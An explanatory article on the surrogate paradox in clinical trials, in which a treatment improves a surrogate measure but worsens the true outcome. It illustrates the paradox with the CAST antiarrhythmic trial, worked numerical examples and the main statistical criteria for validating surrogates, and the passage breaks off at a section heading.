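# The surrogate paradox, and whether a surrogate valid for one kind of treatment is valid for another

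## What is a surrogate endpoint, and why is correlation with the outcome not enough?

A surrogate endpoint, or surrogate, is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about when they judge a treatment. For example, they may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, or tumour shrinkage instead of survival. The surrogate is quicker or cheaper to measure, and it is usually correlated with the outcome, so patients with better readings tend to do better. But a treatment can improve the reading and leave patients worse off, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. A surrogate that worked for one kind of treatment may also fail for another. The same question arises for tests of AI systems, whose scores stand in for the systems' ability to do harm in the world, but this is an analogy that no medical result establishes.

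### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The standard example comes from cardiology. By the 1980s doctors knew that some heart attack survivors had many ventricular premature beats, which are early extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. These patients had an unusually high risk of sudden death. Some drugs eliminated the extra beats, so the reasoning was that they should also prevent deaths, as Mike Lauer of the US National Institutes of Health recounts in *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide. Their makers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other by April 1989, according to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

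Experts had disagreed about the reasoning before the approvals. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, relays the philosopher Bennett Holman's account, in which the FDA and the drug companies jointly organised a conference to settle whether trials of these drugs had to count deaths or could count suppressed beats. The cardiologist who led the panel had company support and built a coalition in favour of counting suppressed beats. The FDA agreed, although several of its own staff acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a benefit. Leefmann assumes that Holman's account is right and does not check it independently. A 1980 trial of lorcainide, a drug of the same class, could also have served as a warning, because 9 of 49 treated patients died, compared with one on placebo. But the investigators put this down to chance and did not publish the results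 until 1993, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

The US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) began enrolling patients in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) in 1987. Lauer recalls that many doctors thought such a trial unethical because it seemed obvious to them that the drugs worked. NHLBI's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* describes the design. Patients had to have at least six extra heartbeats an hour and a limited pumping capacity. In the first phase, they took the drugs openly while doctors looked for one that suppressed the extra beats. Only patients whose extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent entered the second phase, where they were randomly assigned an active drug or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which.

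Before randomization, the investigators had confirmed in every patient that the drugs suppressed the beats, which were the surrogate, so a failure to suppress them could not explain the trial's result.

The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of ten months, 33 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died of an arrhythmia or had a cardiac arrest, against 9 of the 725 on placebo. These counts include cardiac arrests that patients survived, though people often retell them all as sudden deaths. In all, 56 patients on the drugs and 22 on placebo died. These figures led the trial to drop both drugs in April 1989, after an independent safety board reviewed the interim data on the 11th. The final count, which included a few more patients, was 63 deaths among 755 on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, as Journal Watch (1991) reported.

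CAST also included a third drug, moricizine, which the FDA had not yet approved. The investigators continued the trial with moricizine alone, under a protocol meant to enroll patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). They stopped that part early too, again because of excess deaths.

In the book *Deadly Medicine*, the writer Thomas Moore estimated that antiarrhythmic drugs killed more than 50,000 people outside the trial in a two-year period during CAST's enrolment. Cardiologists have disputed that estimate. Anderson, Pratt and colleagues (1997), in *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, looked for a temporary rise in American coronary death rates as sales of the drugs rose and fell. They found a steady decline, from 126 per 100,000 in 1985 to 110 in 1988, near the peak of sales, and 103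 in 1990. An excess of 6,000 to 25,000 deaths a year would have fallen well outside their confidence limits.

Better care elsewhere could have hidden part of a rise in national death rates, but a rough calculation also suggests that Moore's figure of 50,000 looks high. If all 200,000 users of encainide and flecainide had faced the excess risk that CAST measured, about 10,000 would have died from it in ten months. Even that may be an overestimate, because many users were not heart-attack survivors with extra beats. The two figures are not fully comparable, since Moore counted antiarrhythmic drugs in general and this calculation covers only two.

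### What it means to say that a treatment made things worse

Some vocabulary makes the CAST result exact. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, define a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives, one that researchers expect to predict benefit or harm on the strength of scientific evidence. The thing that matters in itself, such as survival, is the true outcome. (Manyara and colleagues call it the target outcome.)

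Statisticians say that each patient in CAST has two potential outcomes, the one the patient would have on the drug and the one the patient would have without it. The drug's effect on the patient is the difference between them. Nobody can observe this effect, because the patient either takes the drug or does not.

Average effects are easier to estimate. Let Y(1) be a person's outcome with treatment and Y(0) their outcome without it. The average causal effect is the mean of Y(1) over everyone minus the mean of Y(0) over everyone. A randomised trial estimates it by assigning treatment at random. Assignment then doesn't depend on how ill people are, so the two groups, or arms, differ only by chance before treatment, and the average outcome in each arm estimates what the other arm's would have been with the same treatment or lack of it. In CAST, 8.3 per cent of the treated patients died, compared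 with 3.5 per cent of the rest. The treatment therefore raised the risk of death by an estimated 4.8 percentage points on average, or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated for ten months.

The surrogate also has potential values, S(1) and S(0), so we can define the treatment's average causal effect on it. In CAST, the drugs' average causal effect on the extra beats was large and favourable, but their average causal effect on the outcome in the same patients was harmful.

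An average causal effect is an average over a particular population, which in CAST was people with a recent heart attack and a damaged heart. Doctors still prescribe flecainide to patients whose hearts are structurally normal. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (Tsiachris, Kotoulas and colleagues, 2025) argues that guidelines have extended the CAST result too far, to kinds of heart disease the trial didn't cover. Most of the paper's long-term evidence is observational, and it calls for randomised trials.

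### Why researchers use surrogates at all

Medicine has continued to use surrogates since CAST, for good reasons. Before the main trial, NHLBI ran a pilot study with 500 patients and four drugs, which was large enough to show that some of the drugs suppressed extra beats but far too small to show their effect on deaths. Every patient who wears a heart monitor for a day provides a count of extra beats, whereas only 89 of the 1,498 patients in the final analysis of encainide and flecainide had died after ten months. Because so few patients die, a trial that measures mortality needs many patients or many years, and both cost money.

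Slow diseases make the problem worse. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) discusses chronic kidney disease, where the most important outcome is kidney failure, which means dialysis or a transplant. Only a minority of patients reach it, often after 10 to 20 years. No company could run a trial of an early treatment for that long, so researchers instead measure how fast the kidneys' filtering rate declines, which takes about three years. In the AIDS epidemic, patients could not wait for survival data, so regulators approved the first wave of antiviral drugs based on a rise in CD4 cells, a kind of immune cell.

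Surrogates are now common. Manyara and colleagues report that between 17 and 78 per cent of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the field and on what counts as a surrogate. Taylor and colleagues cite reviews in which more than half of all drug approvals in the United States and Europe rested on surrogates. Surrogates save money by allowing smaller, shorter trials. Besides risking a wrong answer about benefit, such trials are too small and short to detect many harms.

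### A correlate is not thereby a surrogate

A surrogate is not trustworthy just because it correlates closely with the outcome. The biostatisticians Fleming and DeMets wrote in 1996 that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". They set a much stronger requirement, that the treatment's effect on the surrogate should predict its effect on the outcome.

Even a perfect correlation between the surrogate and the true outcome is not enough. Baker and Kramer (2003) show this in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*, using a graph with the surrogate on the horizontal axis and the true outcome on the vertical axis. They assume a perfect correlation within each arm of a trial, so all the patients in an arm lie on one straight line. The line is steeper for the treated arm than for the control arm, and with that difference the surrogate and the true outcome can lead to opposite conclusions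 about the treatment.

Invented numbers show how. Suppose that high values are bad on both scales, and that each arm has three patients.

Control arm: surrogate 8, 10, 12 (mean 10); outcome 8, 10, 12 (mean 10).

Treated arm: surrogate 4, 6, 8 (mean 6); outcome 8, 12, 16 (mean 12).

In the control arm the outcome, a harm, equals the surrogate, and in the treated arm it is twice the surrogate, so the correlation between them is 1 in both arms. The treatment lowers the mean surrogate from 10 to 6, which looks like a large benefit, but raises the mean harm from 10 to 12. A researcher who measured only the surrogate would see it fall and could not detect the increase in harm.

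With lines through the origin, the reversal happens whenever the ratio of the slopes (treated over control) exceeds the ratio of the mean surrogates (control over treated). Here the ratio of the slopes is 2 and the ratio of the mean surrogates is 10/6, or about 1.67. If a treatment lowers the surrogate from 10 to 6 but has no effect on the outcome, which stays at 10 on average, the slope in the treated arm is 10/6, exactly the threshold. Any harm the treatment does by another route then makes the average outcome worse than in the control arm, even though the surrogate has improved.

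Baker and Kramer give a medical reason why the slopes might differ in practice. Adenomas are growths in the bowel, some of which turn into cancer, and trials had shown that aspirin reduces them. Even if every bowel cancer starts as an adenoma, some adenomas are more dangerous than others. The share of people who get cancer is the share with an adenoma, times the fraction of adenomas that are dangerous, times the chance that a dangerous one becomes cancer. In another invented example, 40 in 100 untreated people have an adenoma, a tenth of the adenomas are dangerous, and half of the dangerous ones become cancer, which makes 2 cancers. If a drug lowers the number of people with an adenoma to 30 but a fifth of their adenomas are dangerous, and half of those still become cancer, there are 3 cancers. A real trial of the drug finasteride showed a similar pattern in prostate cancer. Fewer men on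 the drug had the cancer, but a larger fraction of their cancers were high-grade. We can't tell from the number of cancers whether more men on the drug would die of the disease.

If the two lines coincide, a lower surrogate always means a lower outcome, and the problem doesn't arise. Coinciding lines are the graphical form of the main condition in Prentice's 1989 paper, *Surrogate Endpoints Definition and Operational Criteria*. Researchers could also handle two different lines if they knew both in advance. Baker and Kramer think they rarely do, because different treatments produce different lines and earlier trials estimate each line with error.

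### Association between patients and association between trials

"Correlation" can refer to two different facts about a surrogate. Individual-level association is how well the surrogate predicts the outcome from person to person. You can see it by plotting one dot per patient. Trial-level association is how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome from one trial to the next. You can see it by plotting one dot per trial, with the effect on the surrogate along one axis and the effect on the outcome along the other. The invented trial above has a perfect individual-level association in each arm. On the trial-level plot, it is a single dot at minus 4 for the surrogate and plus 2 for the outcome, so the effect on the outcome is in the wrong direction.

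CAST also had both. Patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests at about 0.6 times the rate of patients whose beats were harder to suppress, and most of that gap remained after adjustment for age, heart failure and other differences. Without a placebo group, a cardiologist would have seen responders outlive non-responders and credited the drugs. The association was real, but it reflected the responders' lower underlying risk, and the drugs were killing some of these lower-risk patients.

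Only the trial-level association bears directly on a new treatment. A correlation within one arm compares people who all received the same treatment, so it cannot show what happens when the treatment changes. Each dot on the trial-level plot is a pair of average causal effects, one on the surrogate and one on the outcome, and randomisation protects both from bias due to differences between patients. Agencies that decide whether a health system should pay for a drug rank the evidence accordingly. In the framework that Taylor and colleagues describe, trial-level association counts most, followed by individual-level association and then biological plausibility. The decline in kidney filtering does very well by this standard. Across 66 randomised trials, treatment effects on the three-year decline accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation in treatment effects on the clinical outcome, which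 was mostly kidney failure or a severe loss of function.

Each dot requires a trial that measured both the surrogate and the true outcome, and few surrogates have 66 such trials. Baker and Kramer warn that there are usually too few data for the method and that its predictions often span a very wide range. The dots also come from existing treatments, and Taylor and colleagues note that evidence from one class of treatment may no longer rank highest when applied to another class. Prentice had made the same point with blood pressure, which may be a useful surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure but is unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol.

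## How can a treatment improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome?

The two straight lines in Baker and Kramer's graph show a reversal but not its cause. The treated patients' line might differ because the drug has a side effect, because the patients already differed before the trial, or because the drug improves the surrogate in people who gain nothing from the improvement. Since 2007, statisticians have worked out a short list of causes, at least one of which must be present whenever the paradox occurs. This literature usually defines the surrogate and the outcome so that higher values are better. For CAST, the surrogate would then be the suppression of extra beats and the outcome survival.

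### Two definitions

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined the surrogate paradox by three facts that hold together:

- The treatment has a positive average causal effect on the surrogate.
- The surrogate has a positive average causal effect on the true outcome.
- The treatment has a negative average causal effect on the true outcome.

The second item is a hypothetical comparison between the average outcome if somebody set everyone's surrogate to a good value and the average outcome if they set it to a bad one, changing nothing else. Chen and colleagues concluded that the signs of the first two effects do not determine the sign of the third. They called a surrogate consistent if the paradox cannot occur with it, so that the sign of the treatment's effect on the surrogate gives the sign of its effect on the outcome.

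The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, in *Surrogate Measures and Consistent Surrogates* (2013), relaxed the second item to require only that the surrogate and the outcome be positively associated, for whatever reason. Both definitions are still in use. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, use the association, while *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) uses the causal effect.

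VanderWeele's definition is easier to apply because anyone with patient records can check whether people with better readings live longer. Testing whether the reading itself makes them live longer would require changing the reading and nothing else, which is rarely possible. For example, doctors can suppress extra heartbeats with a drug or a surgical procedure, but either one also affects the heart in other ways.

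Whether CAST is a surrogate paradox therefore depends on the definition. It meets VanderWeele's definition because patients with fewer extra beats lived longer. It meets Chen and colleagues' definition only if suppressing the beats would have saved lives had the drugs done nothing else, which CAST could not test.

The definitions also differ on surrogates that are only markers. Suppose a soap removes tobacco stains from smokers' fingers, but its fumes damage their lungs. People with clean fingers have healthier lungs on average, so this is a surrogate paradox under VanderWeele's definition. It isn't one under Chen and colleagues' definition, because clean fingers don't protect the lungs. Since researchers often choose a surrogate before they know whether it is a cause or a marker, VanderWeele's broader definition covers more of the mistakes they can make.

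### VanderWeele's proposition

VanderWeele's Proposition 3 gives conditions under which the reversal cannot happen. Its causal diagram has four variables. A is the treatment (1 for treated, 0 for untreated), S is the surrogate, Y is the outcome, and U stands for everything else about a person that influences both S and Y, such as age or the state of the heart. The arrows are:

A → S → Y

A → Y

U → S and U → Y

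The arrow from A straight to Y represents the direct effect, the part of the treatment's effect that doesn't pass through the surrogate. No arrow runs from U to A, because the trial assigns treatment at random.

The proposition has two conditions, which Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, restate. Both must hold within every group of people who share the same value of U:

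1. The average outcome does not fall when A goes from 0 to 1 at a fixed value of S, and it does not fall when S rises at a fixed value of A.
2. For every level of the surrogate, the treatment does not reduce the chance that S exceeds that level.

If both hold, the treatment cannot lower the average outcome.

To see why, we can look at one group of patients with background u and write m(a, s, u) for the average outcome of those with treatment a and surrogate value s. The average outcome in each arm is m averaged over the surrogate values in that arm. We can get from the untreated average to the treated average in two steps. The first step replaces the untreated patients' surrogate values with the treated patients' values but keeps the untreated outcomes m(0, s, u). Condition 2 guarantees that this shifts the surrogate values upwards or leaves them unchanged, and by condition 1 higher values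 never go with worse outcomes, so the average cannot fall. The second step keeps the new surrogate values and switches from m(0, s, u) to m(1, s, u). By condition 1 this cannot lower the outcome at any value of s, so again the average cannot fall.

In symbols, the treatment's effect in the group is the sum of two terms:

Direct part: Σ [m(1, s, u) − m(0, s, u)] × P(s | treated, u)

Surrogate part: Σ m(0, s, u) × [P(s | treated, u) − P(s | untreated, u)]

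The sums run over the values of s. Neither term can be negative under the two conditions. Randomisation makes the mix of backgrounds the same in both arms apart from chance, so the overall effect, which averages over the groups, cannot be negative either.

The three causes follow from reversing this argument. If the treatment lowers the average outcome, at least one of the terms is negative in at least one group. If the direct part is negative, the treatment does harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. If the surrogate part is negative, the treatment has either lowered the surrogate where a higher value would help or raised it over a range where a higher value does harm. If the surrogate helps some people, the treatment has improved it in the wrong ones, which is a failure of transitivity. If the surrogate helps nobody, something else must explain why patients with better readings do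 better than others in the same arm, and this is confounding.

So a reversal requires an opposing direct effect, confounding or a failure of transitivity, but none of these guarantees a reversal. Most drugs have some side effects and most surrogates share some causes with the outcome, yet the surrogate often correctly indicates whether a treatment helps or harms, because the harmful contribution is smaller than the helpful one. These conditions can also occur together, so finding one in a trial does not rule out the others.

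### A direct effect that outweighs the gain

Suppose that each extra point on the surrogate adds 2 points to the outcome for everyone. One drug raises the surrogate by 3 points, which adds 6 points to the outcome. It also damages an organ unrelated to the surrogate, which lowers the outcome by 8 points, so patients end up 2 points worse off. A second drug also raises the surrogate by 3 points but affects the outcome only through the surrogate, so its patients gain 6 points.

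A trial that measured only the surrogate would give the same result for both drugs. Studying the surrogate more closely wouldn't distinguish them either, because it does improve the outcome, by the same amount in every patient. On Baker and Kramer's graph, the line for patients on the first drug is as steep as the line for untreated patients but 8 points lower.

Ma and colleagues discuss trials that use the state of a cancer after six months in place of overall survival. Chemotherapy may hold back the tumour and still shorten life by damaging the heart, kidneys or lungs, which the six-month assessment doesn't measure.

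Whether a surrogate ranks harmful drugs correctly depends on how the damage grows as the drug gets stronger. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* contrasts a long-term risk of lethal toxicity that is independent of the surrogate with one that increases in proportion to the benefit gained through it. In the invented example, if the damage is always 8 points, a drug that raised the surrogate by 4 points would leave patients no better or worse off, and one that raised it by 5 would leave them 2 points better off. The surrogate would still rank drugs with this side effect correctly, but a researcher would need to know that they help patients only if they raise it by more than 4 points. If the damage is instead 8 points for every 3 points of improvement in the surrogate, doubling the improvement to 6 points adds 12 points through the surrogate but takes away 16 through the side effect. The net loss doubles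 from 2 points to 4, so the drug of this kind with the best surrogate result would be the worst for patients.

CAST is probably an example of this, since antiarrhythmic drugs can provoke dangerous heart rhythms. But the investigators randomised the drugs, not the extra beats, so the trial measured only the drugs' total effect on deaths. It could not show whether suppressing the beats by itself helped a little, did nothing or did harm.

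### Confounding between the surrogate and the outcome

Confounding can produce a reversal with no direct effect at all. Let U be 1 for people with a robust constitution and 0 for frail people, with half the population in each group. Doctors treat a random half of the patients, so A is also 0 or 1 equally often. The surrogate and the outcome follow two rules:

S = 3U + A + noise

Y = 5U − S

The noise has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and is unrelated to U and A. In this invented world the surrogate is bad for people. Each extra point of S takes a point off Y. But robust people have higher readings, and they also have better outcomes for other reasons. The group averages are:

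| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Frail (U = 0) | S = 0, Y = 0 | S = 1, Y = −1 |
| Robust (U = 1) | S = 3, Y = 2 | S = 4, Y = 1 |

Both S and Y increase from top to bottom in either column, which is what a doctor comparing patients would notice. The treatment's effect appears from left to right in either row, where S goes up by 1 and Y goes down by 1.

S and Y are positively correlated. U and A each have a variance of 0.25, so the variance of S is 9 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.5. The covariance of U and S is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so the covariance of S and Y is 5 × 0.75 − 3.5 = 0.25. The correlation is about 0.09 across all patients and 0.20 within either arm.

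The reversal can also occur when the correlations are stronger. Those above are weak enough that a careful researcher might reject the surrogate. But if constitution matters more, and the second rule becomes Y = 20U − S, the correlation across all patients rises to about 0.72, while the treatment still raises S by 1 and lowers Y by 1. The stronger correlation makes the surrogate more tempting to use, but all of its predictive power here comes from U.

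The problem remains even when the treatment is randomised. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues point out that the surrogate is measured after treatment starts, so it isn't randomised, and patients with high readings can differ in other ways from patients with low ones.

In a trial that recorded both S and Y, one clue would be that treated and untreated patients with the same reading have different average outcomes. If the noise follows a normal curve, 82 per cent of untreated patients with a reading of exactly 2 are robust. The drug raises everyone's reading by a point, so only 18 per cent of treated patients with that reading are robust, and the rest are frail. The average outcome at that reading is about 2.1 in the untreated arm and −1.1 in the treated arm. An analyst would probably mistake this gap for a harmful direct effect, although the drug has none.

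The two-step argument behind Proposition 3 still works if a researcher ignores U and compares the arms at each value of the surrogate, and *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) sets out conditions for this. One condition, which fails here, is that treated patients do no worse than untreated patients with the same surrogate value. Checking it requires data on the outcome, and a trial that has those data does not need a surrogate. Anyone who relies on an earlier trial instead has to assume that the surrogate and the outcome will be related in the same way in the new trial. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) examines how far that relation could shift before the new treatment's average effect on the outcome turned negative.

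The example does not meet Chen and colleagues' definition of the paradox, because the surrogate's causal effect on the outcome is −1. Confounding in the opposite direction can produce a case that only their definition covers. In a linear model that Ma and colleagues present, the treatment raises the surrogate by 1 point, and each point of the surrogate adds 1 to the outcome. The treatment also has a direct effect of −2 on the outcome, so everyone ends up a point worse off. But a background factor raises the surrogate and strongly lowers the outcome, so within each arm patients with higher readings do worse. VanderWeele's definition excludes this case, which matters little in practice because researchers would be unlikely to adopt a surrogate that was associated with worse outcomes.

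### A failure of transitivity

When a treatment affects a person only through the surrogate, it improves that person's outcome if it improves the surrogate and that same change in the surrogate improves the outcome. This reasoning can fail for averages, because the people whose surrogate the treatment improves may not be the people who benefit from a better surrogate.

Chen and colleagues gave a numerical example in which the surrogate and the outcome are each either good or bad. The treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. Seventy per cent of people are in the first group (U = 1) and 30 per cent are in the second (U = 0). The table gives each effect as a change in probability, so +0.97 means that the chance rises by 97 percentage points.

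| | First group (70%) | Second group (30%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of treatment on the chance of a good surrogate | +0.97 | −0.19 | +0.622 |
| Effect of a good surrogate on the chance of a good outcome | +0.01 | +0.98 | +0.301 |
| Effect of treatment on the chance of a good outcome | +0.0097 | −0.1862 | −0.049 |

The last column is a weighted average of the other two. For the effect of the treatment on the surrogate, the average is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × (−0.19) = 0.679 − 0.057 = 0.622. For the effect of the surrogate on the outcome, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.007 + 0.294 = 0.301. Both averages are well above zero.

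Within a group, the treatment can change the outcome only by changing the surrogate, so its effect on the outcome is the product of the two effects above. That is 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0097 in the first group and −0.19 × 0.98 = −0.1862 in the second. The average effect over everyone is 0.7 × 0.0097 + 0.3 × (−0.1862), or about −0.049.

The smaller group causes the reversal. Out of 1,000 people, 700 are in the first group, where the treatment produces 679 more good readings but only about 7 more good outcomes. The other 300 have 57 fewer good readings and, because their outcomes depend almost entirely on the surrogate, about 56 fewer good outcomes. The net loss is 49 good outcomes per 1,000 people, even though the trial reports 622 more good readings.

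These effects are extreme, but the reversal could occur even if the treatment harmed the second group less. If the treatment didn't change their surrogate, the average effect on the outcome would be about +0.007, a negligible benefit. The average turns negative once the treatment lowers the second group's chance of a good reading by more than 2.3 percentage points. Researchers would have trouble detecting a change that small in a minority they hadn't thought to examine separately.

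In the first group the treatment improves both the surrogate and the outcome, and in the second it worsens both. A researcher who could tell the groups apart would therefore get the sign of the effect on the outcome right. The surrogate gives the wrong sign only when the groups are pooled. A new trial may also enrol a different mix of people from earlier trials, which is a related reason that Shafie Khorassani and colleagues give for including patients' characteristics when they estimate the risk of the paradox.

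*Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions* (Ju and Geng, 2010) attributes the paradox to unobserved confounders, and U in this example is an unobserved variable that influences both the surrogate and the outcome. In VanderWeele's scheme, the example is a failure of transitivity. The two labels differ mostly in wording, but VanderWeele's is more informative. An unobserved variable that only gave some people higher surrogate readings and better outcomes could not produce this result. U has to change both how much the treatment moves the surrogate and how much the surrogate moves the outcome.

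When the surrogate has only two values and the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome, the treatment's average effect on the outcome equals its average effect on the surrogate times the surrogate's average effect on the outcome, plus the covariance of those two effects across groups. The product here is 0.622 × 0.301, or about +0.187, which would be the treatment's effect on the outcome if both effects were the same for everyone. The covariance is about −0.236, because the group with the large effect of treatment on the surrogate has the small effect of the surrogate on the outcome. The sum is −0.049. For a reversal, the covariance has to be negative and larger in magnitude than the product.

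If the surrogate has only two values and the treatment affects the outcome only through it, the paradox can occur only if the treatment worsens the surrogate for some people, as it does here, or a better surrogate harms some people. Otherwise, the treatment's effect on the surrogate times the surrogate's effect on the outcome would be zero or more in every group, and so would the average. Surrogates with three or more levels can fail in subtler ways.

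### Harm to individuals when neither step harms anyone

All of these definitions concern averages, which can hide harm to particular people. Ju and Geng partly addressed this by comparing whole distributions of outcomes instead of means. For example, a treatment could lengthen average survival but lower the chance of surviving the first month. Ma and colleagues went further and counted the people a treatment harms.

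One example is warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. It is very effective at preventing strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, and preventing strokes prolongs life. But it can also cause severe bleeding. So a treatment might lower everyone's risk of stroke, and that might benefit everyone, but some patients could still die because they took the drug.

Ma and colleagues define a harm rate as the share of people who do worse with something than without it. Let c1 be an upper limit on the share whose surrogate the treatment worsens, and c2 an upper limit on the share whose outcome worsens when the surrogate improves. The individual surrogate paradox occurs if the treatment worsens the outcome for more than c1 + c2 of the population. In the most extreme case, both limits are zero, and the treatment worsens some people's outcomes even though it worsens nobody's surrogate and a better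 surrogate worsens nobody's outcome.

Ma and colleagues construct an example in which the treatment raises the share of people with a good surrogate reading from 40 to 80 per cent. In both arms, half of those with a bad reading have a good outcome, compared with three quarters of those with a good reading. Because these proportions are the same in both arms, the example satisfies Prentice's main condition. The treatment raises the share of people with good outcomes from 60 to 70 per cent. (The paper states an average gain of 3 percentage points, but its own probabilities imply 10.) There is no paradox in the averages, since the surrogate and the outcome both improve. Yet the treatment harms 23.5 per cent of people and helps 33.5 per cent, and the difference is the 10-point gain.

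About a third of the people harmed, 8 per cent of the population, had a surrogate that changed from bad to good. The rest, 15.5 per cent, had the same reading with or without the treatment. The treatment harmed all of them through a direct effect, meaning one that bypasses the surrogate. It cannot harm anyone through the surrogate if it never worsens the surrogate and a better surrogate never worsens the outcome. In the example, a quarter of the population has a harmful direct effect. For most of the others the direct effect is neutral or helpful, which is why the average looks fine.

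Ma and colleagues prove that a surrogate with two values is immune to the paradox if the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. Anyone the treatment harms must then have been harmed by a change in the surrogate, either for the worse or for the better, and c1 and c2 already cover both cases. The proof fails with three values because c2 limits the share of people harmed by each step on the scale separately, and different steps may harm different people.

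The individual paradox and the average paradox can therefore each occur without the other. Ma and colleagues' example has only the individual paradox, while Chen and colleagues' example, with its two-valued surrogate and no direct effect, has only the average one. Ma and colleagues write that ruling out the individual paradox with both limits at zero also rules out the average one, but that holds only if neither step really harms anyone, and in Chen and colleagues' example the treatment worsens the surrogate for some people.

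A trial can only put limits on the share of people harmed. Applying Ma and colleagues' formulas to their own example, and assuming the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate, gives a range of zero to 30 per cent. A larger trial would not narrow that range, because each person would still be in only one arm, and we could not see what their outcome would have been in the other.

Because the pairing is unknown, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, rescale the surrogate so that it predicts individual treatment effects as well as possible under the least favourable pairing in a range the analyst considers plausible. If the data don't rule out that the surrogate points the wrong way, the rescaled version shrinks towards zero, which amounts to ignoring the surrogate. In their simulations, this caution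 weakens prediction.

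## Which tests of a surrogate rule the reversal out?

Statisticians have proposed five main criteria for judging whether a surrogate would have been a good replacement for the true outcome in a trial that measured both. A surrogate can meet all five perfectly in a trial where the treatment improves the surrogate but harms patients, because none of them concerns the direction of the effect.

### Five criteria for a good surrogate

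Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measurement for which a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate is also a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. He chose this yes-or-no link because a numerical one would be harder to apply. His main condition is that patients with the same surrogate value have the same outcomes, on the whole, whether or not they received the treatment:

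P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

When this holds, the two lines on Baker and Kramer's graph coincide. The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome, meaning that P(Y | S) differs from P(Y). Prentice added that the treatment must not shift surrogate values in ways whose effects on average risk cancel exactly. He expected this restriction to be harmless in most cases.

The main condition is hard to meet. Prentice considered breast cancer screening trials that would count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. Death rates would have to be the same with and without screening, both among women without an advanced diagnosis and among women with one. For the rates to match among women without the diagnosis, "advanced" would have to cover nearly every cancer that might kill, but for them to match among women with it, the definition would have to be narrow.

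Since few surrogates meet the condition exactly, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed a measure in 1992 of how close a surrogate comes. An analyst estimates the treatment's effect on the outcome once without the surrogate (β) and once while comparing only patients with the same surrogate value (β_S). The proportion of the effect explained is

PE = 1 − β_S / β

If the treatment adds 10 points to the outcome overall but only 2 among patients with the same surrogate value, the proportion of the effect explained by the surrogate (PE) is 80 per cent. PE can fall outside the range of 0 to 100 per cent. In the earlier invented example of frail and robust people, the whole effect passes through the surrogate, but an ordinary linear regression gives a PE of about −15 per cent, because constitution confounds the comparison between treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value.

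The proportion mediated corrects for this by using potential outcomes. Let Y(a, s) be a person's outcome if somebody set the treatment to a and the surrogate to s. Then

PM = [mean Y(1, S(1)) − mean Y(1, S(0))] / [mean Y(1, S(1)) − mean Y(0, S(0))]

PM is the effect of giving everyone the treatment and changing only their surrogate, from its untreated value to its treated one, divided by the total effect. In the frail-and-robust example, PM is correctly 100 per cent. But an analyst can estimate it only by adjusting for everything that influences both surrogate and outcome. Some statisticians also object to setting a biomarker to a chosen value, which may be impossible even in principle, as Wolfson and Henn (2014) note in *Hard, harder, hardest*.

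Frangakis and Rubin avoided that hypothetical in 2002 by sorting people according to the pair S(0), S(1), the readings they would have without and with treatment. They called each group a principal stratum. A person's pair doesn't depend on which arm they end up in, so a comparison of treated and untreated people within a stratum is still a randomised one. For a principal surrogate, the treatment has no effect on people whose reading it doesn't change:

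mean Y(1) = mean Y(0) among people with S(0) = S(1) = s, for every s

Gilbert and Hudgens later called this average causal necessity, meaning that treatment has no average effect on the outcome where it does not change the surrogate. They added average causal sufficiency, which requires that, for some constant C of zero or more, mean Y(1) differs from mean Y(0) in every stratum where treatment changes the surrogate by more than C. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, by Yin, Liu and colleagues, Pearl and Bareinboim constructed one surrogate that predicts treatment effects well but fails the principal surrogacy criterion, and another that meets the criterion but predicts nothing.

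Lauritzen's strong surrogate, from 2004, is the simplest of the five to state. The treatment has no direct effect on the outcome, so

Y(1, s) = Y(0, s) for every person and every s

A surrogate can meet this condition and still fail Prentice's if a background variable U influences both the surrogate and the outcome. Chen and colleagues give a numerical example with a strong surrogate. Among people with a bad reading, about 97 per cent of the untreated have a good outcome but only 10 per cent of the treated do, because the treatment changes which people have bad readings. Prentice's condition fails badly there, and anyone with outcome data from both arms would notice.

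### An example that passes every criterion

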